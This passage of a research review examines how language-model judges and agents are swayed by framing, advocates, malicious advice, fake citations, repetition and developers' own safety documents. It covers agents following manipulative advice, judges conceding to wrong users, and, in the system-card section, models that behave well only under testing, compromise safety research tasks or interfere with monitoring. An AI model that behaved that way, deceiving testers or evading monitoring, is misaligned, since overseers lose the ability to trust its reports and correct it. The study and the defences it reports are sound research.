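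Wu and colleagues think that surrounding detail distracts models from the source's motive. The vignettes contained few facts besides the payment, while a transcript may also contain anecdotes, product features and a discount code. To test this, they compared the shortest quarter of the transcripts with the longest quarter, using the prompt about incentives. The correlation was higher for the short transcripts in 10 of the 12 comparisons and zero for both lengths in the other two. For GPT-4o answering directly in the first person, it was 0.39 for the short transcripts and 0.00 for the long ones.

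Longer segments also contain more information about the product, which the rational model leaves out because it includes only trust and incentives. A judge that learned something useful from a product description would depart from the rational model's predictions without being gullible. Wu and colleagues raise the similar possibility that the language models' judgments also depended on how competent the source was.

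The design would have lowered the correlation anyway. Each rating came from a single answer, whereas the vignette ratings were averages of 10 to 80 answers. Every channel in the sample also had a sponsorship deal, so a vigilant judge could have taken 30 points off every product and still had a correlation near zero, because correlation depends only on differences between the videos. The low correlations are good evidence that the models did not make fine adjustments for motive, but they don't show that the models rated the products too highly.

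All ten models in these experiments date from 2024 or early 2025. Studies from 2026 have tested much newer ones, though on different tasks.

### Recognising bad advice and following it anyway

Robinson and colleagues tested six agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Under malicious advice, the agents lost an average of 41 points overall, with average losses of 50 points when they had to find a safe download among real malware sites, 46 when they had to avoid a scam listing, and 26 when they had to choose a safe fix for a piece of software. Claude Opus 4.8's losses varied more, from 75 points on the malware task to 10 on the software task. Across the 18 combinations of model and task, success without advice had no significant correlation with success under malicious advice.

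The agents could recognise bad advice when asked. Robinson and colleagues had them rate each recommended action from −1 (directly against the goal) to 1 (ideal) before they could see its consequences. Harmful recommendations averaged −0.47 and helpful ones +0.54. The researchers conclude that the agents can evaluate advice but fail because they trust advisers naively. However, asking for a rating may have prompted an evaluation that the agents otherwise skip.

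They tried two remedies. One was a sentence in the agent's instructions saying that the recommendation might be helpful or manipulative, and that it should follow it only if it believed it was correct. The other was a "vigilance harness", a program that keeps the adviser's words away from the decision. One call to the model extracts the recommended action. Another rates that action without seeing the advice, and a third chooses an action independently. The harness uses the rating, v, to update its estimate of the adviser's usefulness, λ:

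λ_new = λ + 0.5 · |v| · (P(adviser is benevolent | v) − λ)

If the two actions differ, the harness follows the adviser only when λ is higher than τ, the agent's estimated success rate without advice.

Under malicious advice, the warning recovered 18 of the 41 lost points and the harness recovered 36. Under helpful advice, the warning removed 16 of the 20 points gained and the harness removed 17. With the harness, an agent therefore gained about 3 points from a good adviser and lost about 4 to a bad one, which is close to ignoring both. Robinson and colleagues' own averages contradict their claim that the harness largely retains the benefit of good advice.

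This follows from the formula. If λ starts at 0.5, P(adviser is benevolent | v) equals (1 + v)/2, so an average helpful recommendation, with v = 0.54, raises λ only to 0.57. The agents succeeded about 70% of the time without advice, so the harness would keep the agent's own choice. In a task with a single decision, the harness would follow the adviser only if v were above about 0.9.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap between what models can detect and what they act on, in a setting close to an investor's work. In one of their scenarios, a venture capital team discusses a firm's customer retention in a chat thread. Four sources give different figures, and the model has to estimate the true one. The researchers varied how an analyst presented a figure that the other sources contradicted, and measured the weight the model gave it:

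weight = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

A weight of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed the analyst. A bare claim had almost no influence, but a plausible description of the method moved the models most of the way to the analyst's figure, and adding valid statistics moved them further. In another version, the analyst reported a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 accounts. This is impossible because sampling error alone would make the interval nearly 60 times wider. Pooled across this scenario and two others, in marketing and public health, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

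When the six models reviewed the analyst's claim on its own, they identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In the full thread, the three Claude models questioned it in only 15% to 29% of their answers, and still endorsed the analyst in about half to three-quarters of those answers.

Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist of the exact flaws to look for. The table shows the weight before and after the checklist, averaged over the three scenarios.

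| Model | Impossible statistics: before → after | Valid statistics: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |

The checklist helped all six models tell valid statistics from impossible ones, widening the gap in trust between the two from 0.10 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4, for example. The paper calls the result blanket scepticism because every model that trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted the valid ones less, but this description is too pessimistic. However, someone reading a pitch rarely knows in advance which flaw to list, and a general instruction to check that the statistics were consistent widened the gap substantially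 only for Claude Opus 4.5.

### Correction or manipulation

A judge model also has to respond when someone disputes its verdict, as a rejected founder might. Basta and colleagues tested seven models with simulated users who tried either to correct a wrong answer or to replace a right one. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro gave up a correct answer in at most 25% of conversations, and their sensitivity (d′) to whether the user was right was between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models had a sensitivity below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B conceded at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong.

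Forceful wording had little effect, though it made the two GPT-6 models less likely to concede. Citations had more effect. The user named a textbook without describing its contents, and the model couldn't look it up. Compared with plain disagreement, this made five of the seven models more likely to concede and four of them worse at telling a correction from a manipulation. Pitches often contain similar references, such as a market report that the reader can't open.

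The researchers also told three of the models to change an answer only if the change survived re-examination or rested on something the model could check. When users claimed authority, the rate at which Llama gave in to users who were wrong fell from 97% to 11%, but the rate for users who were right also fell, from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna likewise changed its answers less often without getting better at recognising valid corrections.

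Models that gave in during arguments did not necessarily break rules. As customer-support agents, five of the seven models, including Llama, never changed an account without valid verification. In that task, the models could rely on a system message that stated whether the customer had passed verification, but a pitch comes with no such message.

### Labels, experts and repetition

Many documents name their sources, and a judge can use the names to decide how much to believe. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as a country's teacher-to-pupil ratio in a particular year. They then told the model that a real news outlet had given a figure, which was the true one multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 outlets varied in reliability and popularity. When two outlets of different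 reliability gave the same figure for the same question, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable outlet only 51% to 52% of the time. The size of the change correlated about twice as strongly with an outlet's popularity (0.07) as with its reliability (0.03), but both correlations were tiny.

Larger and newer models were better at resisting false figures but no better at taking the source into account. The models did have some knowledge of which outlets are reliable. When the prompt asked them to rate an outlet's reliability before answering, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with published ones. How far their answers moved had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, but only 0.09 with the published ones. Asking about the source made models use more of what they knew, as the prompt about YouTube channels' incentives also did.

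Broad categories of source influence models much more than the names of particular newspapers do. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions and told them that a group of friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer, which was chosen at random and so was wrong half the time. When a wrong answer was attributed to nine experts, the models agreed with it on 37% of reading-comprehension questions and 64% of moral ones. The figures fell to 16% and 39% when the same wrong answers were attributed to other language models, and friends had about as little influence as other models.

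Deferring to experts can be reasonable. The models were right on nearly 90% of the reading-comprehension questions without help. A reader that accurate should be about equally split between its own answer and that of one equally accurate expert who disagrees, and should nearly always defer to nine such experts who answered independently. The models could not know that the experts' answers were random, so they arguably deferred too little. Such deference is risky because anyone can write "nine experts agree". A founder can also quote an expert whom the firm pays, and none of these experiments with labels tested whether models would discount for the payment.

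In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, product or organisation. The sources were also invented, so the models could not rely on an outlet's reputation. Eleven of the 13 gave more weight to both government agencies and newspapers than to individuals or social media accounts.

This order reversed when the researchers showed a social media account's table twice. All 13 models then preferred it to the government's, and their preferences shifted by about 30 points on average. Separate tables from two different accounts had a similar effect, at 34 points. But when both accounts were named above a single table, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government. The models therefore responded far more to the repeated text than to the number of sources. A founder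 who puts the same growth figure in the summary, on a slide and in the closing paragraph has supplied only one piece of evidence, but a judge model with this weakness might count it as several.

Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without the repetition, and added a prompt to consider the sources. In a test that set a government source against repeated text with no source, this cut the effect of repetition by 79% while keeping 72.5% of the model's original preference for the government source. They tested only short factual tables with two possible answers, and the model could not reason before choosing, so the method may work less well on a long pitch that repeats a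 claim in different words.

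## What happens when a model reads an incident report or a developer's own safety document?

People often write incident reports about events they took part in. A nurse reporting a dosing error, for example, has a reason to play down her part in it, and a judge model asked who was at fault may have no other account to read. An AI developer's safety document raises the same problem, because the company that wrote it also built the model, ran most of the tests and profits from the release.

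### Disputes told by one of the parties

Farzi, Dietz and Carton, in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, tested the narrator's influence by changing only one name. They used real arguments between Wikipedia editors, each ending in a personal attack by one of them. In some copies they replaced one editor's username with "Me", as if that person had submitted the transcript. Four models then judged whose behaviour was more problematic, who made a personal attack, and whether the conversation ended in one. In half of the tests, the researchers cut the attack from the transcript.

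| | Attack shown, usernames only | Attack shown, attacker is "Me" | Attack hidden, usernames only | Attack hidden, attacker is "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blamed the attacker | 66.7% | 58.5% | 48.2% | 38.3% |
| Identified the attacker | 78.5% | 72.0% | 46.3% | 40.0% |
| Detected an attack | 75.8% | 75.0% | 29.7% | 29.9% |

The models noticed the attack about as often as before but blamed the attacker less. Even when a model had detected the attack, blame on the attacker fell from 67.7% to 57.7%. When the attack was hidden and the attacker was the narrator, the models did little better than picking a speaker at random, which would be right 36.1% of the time.

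The averages don't show how much the models differed. Blame fell by 18 to 22 points for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, by 3 to 7 for Mistral 7B, and by only 1 or 2 for GPT-4.1 mini. Because the strongest effects come from small open models, and even GPT-4.1 mini is old by now, the experiment provides little evidence about current commercial systems.

Farzi and colleagues also report that up to 40.6% of correct blame judgements became wrong when the attacker was the narrator. Much of this is probably random variation, since 17.1% of correct detections also became wrong when the attack was hidden, even though the overall detection rate did not fall.

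Some leaning towards the narrator may be reasonable. People who ask others to judge a dispute are perhaps more often the injured party than the aggressor, so a judge that can't see the attack could sensibly be a little less likely to blame the narrator. This reason is much weaker when the text shows the attack. The answer label is also a problem. To blame the narrator, a model had to answer "Me", which is ambiguous, and it may have avoided that answer because it sounds like a confession. A label such as "the person reporting" would have removed the ambiguity.

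*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used larger models and longer accounts. The accounts came from 2,939 posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the posts, and four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged them. Retelling a story from a different point of view changed the verdict in 24.3% of cases, compared with 7.5% for trivial edits such as altering the weather. Verdicts therefore depend on how a story is told, but the change can be for or against the narrator.

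The prompts may also have caused some of the flips. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva adapted the evaluation prompt to each format, and in a separate test of structured prompts, verdicts on the same story agreed only 67.6% of the time when the instructions were arranged differently. Adding an open self-justification, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here," tended to make the models blame the narrator more, so they seem to discount an advocate who simply protests innocence.

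Whoever writes an official incident report has more control over the account than the editors had in the Wikipedia experiment. A nurse writing a report decides which events to mention, whereas the editors' transcript was complete until the researchers cut it. Models already work with such reports. Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, had four models look for the root causes of 19 real radiotherapy incidents, and *PSEBench* (2026) tests how well models triage patient-safety events under legal rules. Both studies measure the quality of the analysis, but no published experiment appears to have given models different parties' accounts of the same real medical or workplace incident.

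### System cards and safety cases as advocacy

A system card is a document in which an AI developer reports a model's capabilities, safety tests, known limitations and safeguards. It consists mostly of results, whereas a safety case is an argument that the system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting.

Incident reports and developers' safety documents are both advocate-written context. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) warns that confirmation bias and conflicted incentives can weaken a safety case written by the model's developer. Ryan Greenblatt argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases* that companies would be under pressure to make the case look as good as possible, especially if they would release the model anyway. He also worries that researchers who set out to argue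 that a model is safe may, in good faith, stop looking for evidence that it isn't. He would prefer a "risk report" that gives the strongest arguments on both sides, with comments from outside reviewers.

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog doubted that a new name would change what the writers were willing to say. A risk report can also be selective. Anthropic's first ran to 104 pages, but a critical review, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, found some risks missing and proposed adding a section called "Risks Not Considered".

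Developers can fairly answer the charge of advocacy by pointing out that they describe many of their methods, let outside organisations test their models, and publish results that make them look bad. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic had no obvious motive to exaggerate this result, so a rational reader should give it close to full weight.

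Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, said in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the card reported this and other declines in safety quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. Its analysts called this the clearest sign that the card presented the model as better than the evidence showed. They found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors in some areas. Simula frames its own findings too, since its summary gives the sevenfold increase without the underlying rates, and a reader can't tell whether the figure rose from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%.

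Outsiders also can't check everything a card contains. Simula found that several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results depended on internal testing systems, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) also criticizes unverifiable claims, and adds that cards are very difficult to compare because companies use such different sections, metrics and risk categories. Milgrom's argument that silence counts as bad news depends on the reader knowing what the seller could have disclosed. If every company reports a different set of tests, a reader can't easily tell whether a company withheld a bad result or never ran the test.

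A more basic objection is that a card for a badly aligned model might read much the same. A model that recognised when developers were testing it could behave well in the tests and badly afterwards, and honest developers would then publish a reassuring card. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is badly aligned. If a well-aligned model would produce clean results 90% of the time and a badly aligned one 80% of the time, then by Bayes' rule clean results should lower that estimate only to 9%.

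Developers who have worked on such documents reply that they also test early snapshots of a model, and that a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point during training. If testing the snapshots cut a badly aligned model's chance of clean results from 80% to 30%, the reader's estimate of the chance that the model is badly aligned should fall to under 4%. The dispute therefore depends on how often the tests would catch a deceptive model, which passing results alone cannot show.

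Barrett and colleagues report an outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, on which six people spent about a day a week for three months. Google DeepMind argued that a model needs both exceptional stealth and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. The argument relied partly on the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind described its evidence for this premise as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees, with no formal threat modelling or worked examples. A judge model that trusted this description without checking the evidence would be more confident in the premise than the text justifies.

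The reviewers offered two counter-examples, neither of which required stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm, but the CrowdStrike example is enough to challenge the premise. The reviewers also praised the document for stating its argument unusually clearly, which allowed them to criticize it.

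### Telling a judge what depends on its verdict

No published study appears to have asked models to estimate risk from differently framed versions of the same system card. *LITMUS* (2026), a related system, assesses the risks of particular uses of AI by searching the scientific literature and sorting passages by whether they support a risk. It doesn't test how a developer's wording affects the answer. The closest experiments each isolate one feature of the situation.

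Anyone who asks a model to assess a safety document is likely to mention what the assessment is for. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such information affects the assessment by having three judge models label 1,520 AI-written replies as safe or unsafe. The replies stayed the same, but the judge's instructions sometimes said that low scores would get the evaluated model retrained, that low scores would get it permanently removed, or that high scores would get it deployed to millions of users.

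The largest effects were on borderline replies, which were subtly harmful or misleading. The table shows the percentage of these replies that each judge labeled unsafe, for prompts from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard.

| Judge and benchmark | No stakes | Retraining | Removal | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, HarmBench | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, WildGuard | 41.3 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
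| DeepSeek-R1 32B, HarmBench | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, WildGuard | 34.9 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, HarmBench | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, WildGuard | 43.3 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 39.3 |

Gupta and colleagues emphasise the fall from 33.1% to 23.3%, but the same judge became slightly stricter under the same condition on WildGuard. Across all four types of reply on both benchmarks, the share called unsafe fell in 46 of 72 comparisons, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. Gupta and colleagues report average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 points, but the averages calculated from their detailed results are 0.3 to 2.6. The 72 comparisons also aren't independent. All three stakes conditions share one baseline, so if that baseline happened to be strict, all three would look lenient.

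The leniency also reduced false alarms. On HarmBench, Qwen2.5 wrongly called 10.0% of the clearly safe replies unsafe without stakes and 7.3% with them. The judges seem mostly to have become more reluctant to call anything unsafe, rather than worse at telling safe from unsafe.

The researchers had expected the prospect of deployment to make judges stricter, and they call the opposite result a paradox. But deployment is a reward for the evaluated model, so we would expect a judge that favours that model to be lenient in all three conditions. The leniency could also be a reaction to any extra paragraph headed "important context". Testing an irrelevant paragraph of the same length would have distinguished these explanations.

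Gupta and colleagues also conclude that the influence is invisible, because they searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in 4,560 judgements and found no mention of the stakes. But the search may not have worked. Its terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should appear occasionally in thousands of passages about harmful requests, so a count of exactly zero is suspicious.

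### Showing a judge an earlier verdict

A developer's document usually includes the developer's own conclusion, and the judge reads it before reaching one of its own. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) measured anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number seen beforehand. Eight models scored 20 short texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one version of the prompt, a note described the text as a revision and gave a "prior score" that was actually a random number below 4. The study collected about 185,000 usable scores from 192,000 model calls.

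Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when shown the note. Scores fell by an average of 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1, but by less than 0.1 for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 9B. Claude's acceptance rate dropped by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14.

Copying the earlier score doesn't fully explain these drops. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36, almost regardless of whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. But on one summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27. The models may have been responding partly to being told that the text had failed before. A real failure would have been useful evidence, and the judges couldn't know that the score was random, so some of the drop may be reasonable. The note also gave an attempt number, so the experiment changed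 several things at once.

The earlier scores were all low, but developers usually judge their own models favourably. A second experiment comes closer to that case. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify marketing messages as compliant, "drifting" or prohibited, and compared its answers with human labels. To 219 messages that were actually drifting or prohibited, they added a wrong label from an earlier assessment. Each message had two possible wrong labels, and if they chose between them at random, about three-quarters of the labels made the message look more acceptable than it was. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. On another 222 messages that an older classifier had mislabelled, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the errors when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did.

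Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier assessment worked on the 219 messages, where its accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. The same kind of warning failed in the test with numerical scores, which used only one summary. Scores fell by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it.

### Models as reviewers of safety arguments

Engineers in fields such as aviation and medical devices have long written assurance cases, structured arguments that a system meets requirements such as safety or security. A safety case is one type. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four assurance cases, including one for a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief. Each model rated each case on four criteria, from 1 (completely correct) to 5 (full of errors). The study used three kinds of prompt and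 five repetitions, which produced 960 reviews.

The models' average ratings all fell between 2.5 and 3.75, but the models hardly agreed on individual ratings. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Kappa is a strict measure here because it treats a 2 and a 3 as complete disagreement, and most ratings were close to the middle. Even so, the choice of model could easily affect a document's rating more than the document's wording does.

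Some of the reviews were useful. The pump's safety case asserted that its designers had dealt with the risk of overdose, but cited no evidence. DeepSeek-R1 pointed this out and asked for test results or a hazard analysis. A vigilant reader of a system card would do the same with an unsupported reassurance. All four models also made mistakes, such as referring to parts of the argument that didn't exist.

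Yu and colleagues had no reference reviews for comparison, so one assessor rated the quality of every review. They also used a format that breaks an argument into short numbered claims and pieces of evidence, which leaves little room for persuasive prose. Their results suggest that a model can find missing evidence when instructed how to look, but they don't show whether it would miss the same gap in a page of confident prose. In related work, such as *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), models write "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim in an assurance case. A model that can write good objections on request may still overlook them when asked only for a risk estimate.

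### An experiment with system cards

A direct test would give judge models several versions of a published card. All but the last version in the table would contain the same measurements. The example uses invented figures.

| Version | How it reports one test |
|---|---|
| Original | Interference with monitoring remained very rare, at 14 of 2,000 runs (previous model: 2 of 2,000). |
| Neutral | The model interfered with monitoring in 14 of 2,000 runs. The previous model did so in 2 of 2,000. |
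| Critical | Interference with monitoring rose sevenfold, from 2 of 2,000 runs to 14 of 2,000. |
| Results only | Interference with monitoring: 14/2,000. Previous model: 2/2,000. |
| Original wording, worse result | Interference with monitoring remained very rare, at 60 of 2,000 runs (previous model: 2 of 2,000). |

Each judge would read one version per call and estimate the probability of several events. A favourable text should lower a risk estimate, so absorption here is the estimate from the neutral version minus the estimate from the original.

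The critical version would show whether a judge swayed by optimistic wording is swayed as easily by critical wording. The results-only table would help check whether the rewriter unintentionally slanted the neutral version, though imperfectly, because a table also omits relevant details such as how realistic the test was. The version with the worse result would identify judges that ignore the wording only because they ignore the whole document. Reviewers sympathetic to the developer and reviewers critical of it should both confirm that the versions make the same claims, with the same hedges.

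Naming an outside auditor as the author of half the copies would also test motivational vigilance, the ability to account for a source's motives. A judge with that ability should give the reassurances in the original wording less weight when the developer is named as the author.

Existing research doesn't clearly predict the result. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli (2026) let models read short notes about the options before making a risky choice. For all six models, describing the options as gains or losses made less difference after two notes than after none. However, most of the notes counted against the risky option, and the prompt format changed too. A system card contains plenty of information, which might weaken the effect of its wording. But some cards run to more than a hundred pages, and Wu and colleagues found that language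 models' trust in sponsored videos matched the rational model less well when the transcripts were long.

The events need clear definitions and deadlines so that forecasts can be scored. Suitable questions might be whether an outside team will publish a method that defeats the model's main safeguards within 90 days, whether the developer will report an incident in which the model acted outside its authorised task within six months, or whether an independent evaluator will measure a higher rate of some behaviour than the rate given in the card. The judges' training data should end before the card's release, because later data might contain the answers.

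Researchers would need far fewer outcomes to detect a large error than a small one. Suppose the true chance of each event is 30%. If absorption lowered a judge's forecasts to 10%, researchers would need about 165 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting the loss of accuracy with the Brier score. If absorption lowered the forecasts only to 25%, they would need about 2,600. The comparison between versions can detect a 5-point shift much more easily, and without waiting for outcomes. It requires many cards, because asking about the same card repeatedly only measures the effect of that card's wording more precisely. If absorption varied between cards with a standard deviation of 6 points, 20 cards would give an average with a standard error of about 1.3 points.

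Versions with identical measurements can't show whether a judge allows for what the developer left out. To test that, researchers could commission an outside audit of each model, agree in advance to use all of its results, and have the judge estimate the risks before and after reading them. A judge that had allowed properly for omissions would sometimes raise its estimate and sometimes lower it, with no change on average. If its estimates rose on average across many cards, it had allowed too little for omissions. The researchers need to use every result because auditors who published only their most alarming findings would push the estimates up even for a judge that had allowed properly for omissions.

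## Why are some judgements moved by framing and others not?

Emotional stories hardly change a model's decision when a written rule settles the case. The best evidence is Chun and Elkins's experiment, which includes the mortgage application described earlier and compares a story of hardship with a neutral passage of similar length.

Chun and Elkins wrote nine such cases, three each in lending, emergency triage and grade appeals. Eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged each version 20 times. The share of favourable decisions was 0.1 percentage points lower with emotional stories than with neutral passages (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4). More intense stories had no more effect than mild ones.

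The paper's headline figure is Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions:

h = 2·arcsin(√p₁) − 2·arcsin(√p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of favourable decisions with and without the story. The models' h was 0.003, which Chun and Elkins compare with 0.3 to 0.8 for people. If 34% of applicants succeeded without a story, an h of 0.003 would change that share by about 0.14 percentage points. An h of 0.3 would raise it to 49%, and an h of 0.8 to 73%.

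The effect stayed small when Chun and Elkins made the story harder to ignore. In the most demanding version, they deleted the rule that made such stories inadmissible and placed the story among the facts of the case. Favourable decisions rose by 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Chun and Elkins treat a change under 3 points as negligible, but the confidence interval extended to 5.8 points, so a modest effect is still possible.

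A direct instruction could change the models' judgements. A one-line order to approve regardless raised approvals from 34% to 85%, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost unaffected.

A pilot that used stronger stories, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, provides less convincing evidence. The rate of favourable decisions rose by only 0.6 points, yet the reported share of paired decisions that differed was 43%, compared with 2.9% in the main experiment. If about a third of decisions are favourable, about 45% of pairs would differ if unrelated cases were paired at random, so the pairs may have been matched wrongly.

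### How far the result reaches

A founder's pitch differs from these cases because its claims are relevant to the decision and no rule fixes the answer. When Chun and Elkins added five immigration cases, they excluded rules with waivers or exceptions because a story might affect the correct legal answer under those rules. This made the experiment cleaner but removed the cases most like a pitch. Favourable decisions in the five added cases rose by 0.8 points, a small but statistically significant effect.

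Three other cases had rules that left room for judgement. Stories raised the rate of favourable decisions by 2.3 points on average, and by 8.2 points in the case that depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress". The interval for that case ran from −1.5 to +17.9, so the estimate is consistent with no effect or with a large one.

The comparison with people is weaker than the comparison between stories, because no people judged these cases. The human figures come from other experiments, many of which had no rule that fixed the answer. The closest are 48 studies in which jurors had to disregard inadmissible evidence, with an h of about 0.30 to 0.45. But inadmissible evidence can still be informative. An unlawfully obtained confession may well be true, whereas a hardship story can't change a credit score.

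*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) offers a better comparison because it gave people and GPT-4o the same simulated war crimes appeal. The experiment varied how sympathetically the case portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent but not to sympathy. Professional judges did the opposite, while students behaved much like GPT-4o. Some of the gap that Chun and Elkins describe may therefore depend on which people are compared with the models. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (University of Chicago Law School) describes a later experiment on deciding which jurisdiction's law applies. Models applied the rules consistently and without error, while human judges were inconsistent.

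Emotional appeals to simulated jurors had larger but less predictable effects. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) used 500 invented criminal cases designed to divide opinion. Twenty models played jurors with different backgrounds and chose a verdict with or without an emotional statement from the defendant. The statement changed the severity of the verdict in 14% to 32% of cases, depending on the model, and made verdicts harsher on average for 15 of the 20 models. Gemini 3 Flash became more lenient in 15% of cases and harsher in 5%, while Claude Opus 4.6 became more lenient in 8% and harsher in 14%.

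These statements also contained information about the case. In one, a woman accused of killing her partner says that he came at her with a bottle, which supports self-defence, but she also admits that she reacted. Some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt. Wu didn't compare the statements with a neutral one of the same length or report how often verdicts changed when the same prompt was repeated, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of emotion. But it suggests that an advocate can't rely on an emotional appeal to help, even when no rule decides the case.

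### One vote in two wordings

Changing the wording had a far larger effect in a voting task with no story. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, told 82 models to imagine that every living person must choose option A or option B. In the first wording, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half choose B. In the second, those who choose B die if more than half choose A, but everyone survives if more than half choose B. The same votes lead to the same deaths under both wordings, except in an exact tie, which the second wording doesn't cover.

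The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first wording and 68.8% with the second. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models rose only from 25% to 35%. Each model answered each wording 20 times at a setting that allows little random variation. The results are therefore better treated as 82 models' reactions to one pair of prompts than as thousands of independent answers.

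Both wordings are logically complete, except for the tie, but each emphasizes a different fact. The first states that A is always safe and leaves the reader to work out that a majority for B saves everyone. The second does the reverse. Wang and Zhang did not test a version that states both facts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on advice, a change of this kind nearly removed the difference between gain and loss descriptions.

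Switching options when the wording changes may even be sensible. A purely selfish voter should choose A both times, but a voter who cares about other people has to guess how the others will vote, and if everyone reads the same text, its wording is a clue. Among the models that gave a valid answer, 95% chose A after the first wording, so a vote for B would have meant death without saving anyone. After the second, 77% chose B, so a vote for B would have been safe.

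The 64-point change in the voting task shows that precise numbers and rules don't make a judgement stable by themselves. The rules determine who dies but leave open how much a voter should risk for other people. The change doesn't measure absorption, because the task has no advocate and no fact to estimate, and reasonable voters can disagree about the answer.

### When a rule settles the answer

The contrast between the mortgage and the vote suggests that framing matters only where the rules or the evidence leave the answer open. Other results fit this explanation. The tilt in OptimismBench vanished when a scenario stated the base rate, because the stated figure was the answer. In the Wikipedia disputes, models still noticed the attack when the attacker was the narrator, because it was in the text, but they blamed the attacker less often, since assigning blame required a judgement.

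A fixed rule could lead the model to ignore the story, or it could make the decision so clear that the story may have too little influence to reverse it. If a story tripled the odds of approval, it would raise a 50% approval rate to 75%, but a 0.2% rate to only 0.6%, a change too small for an experiment of this size to detect.

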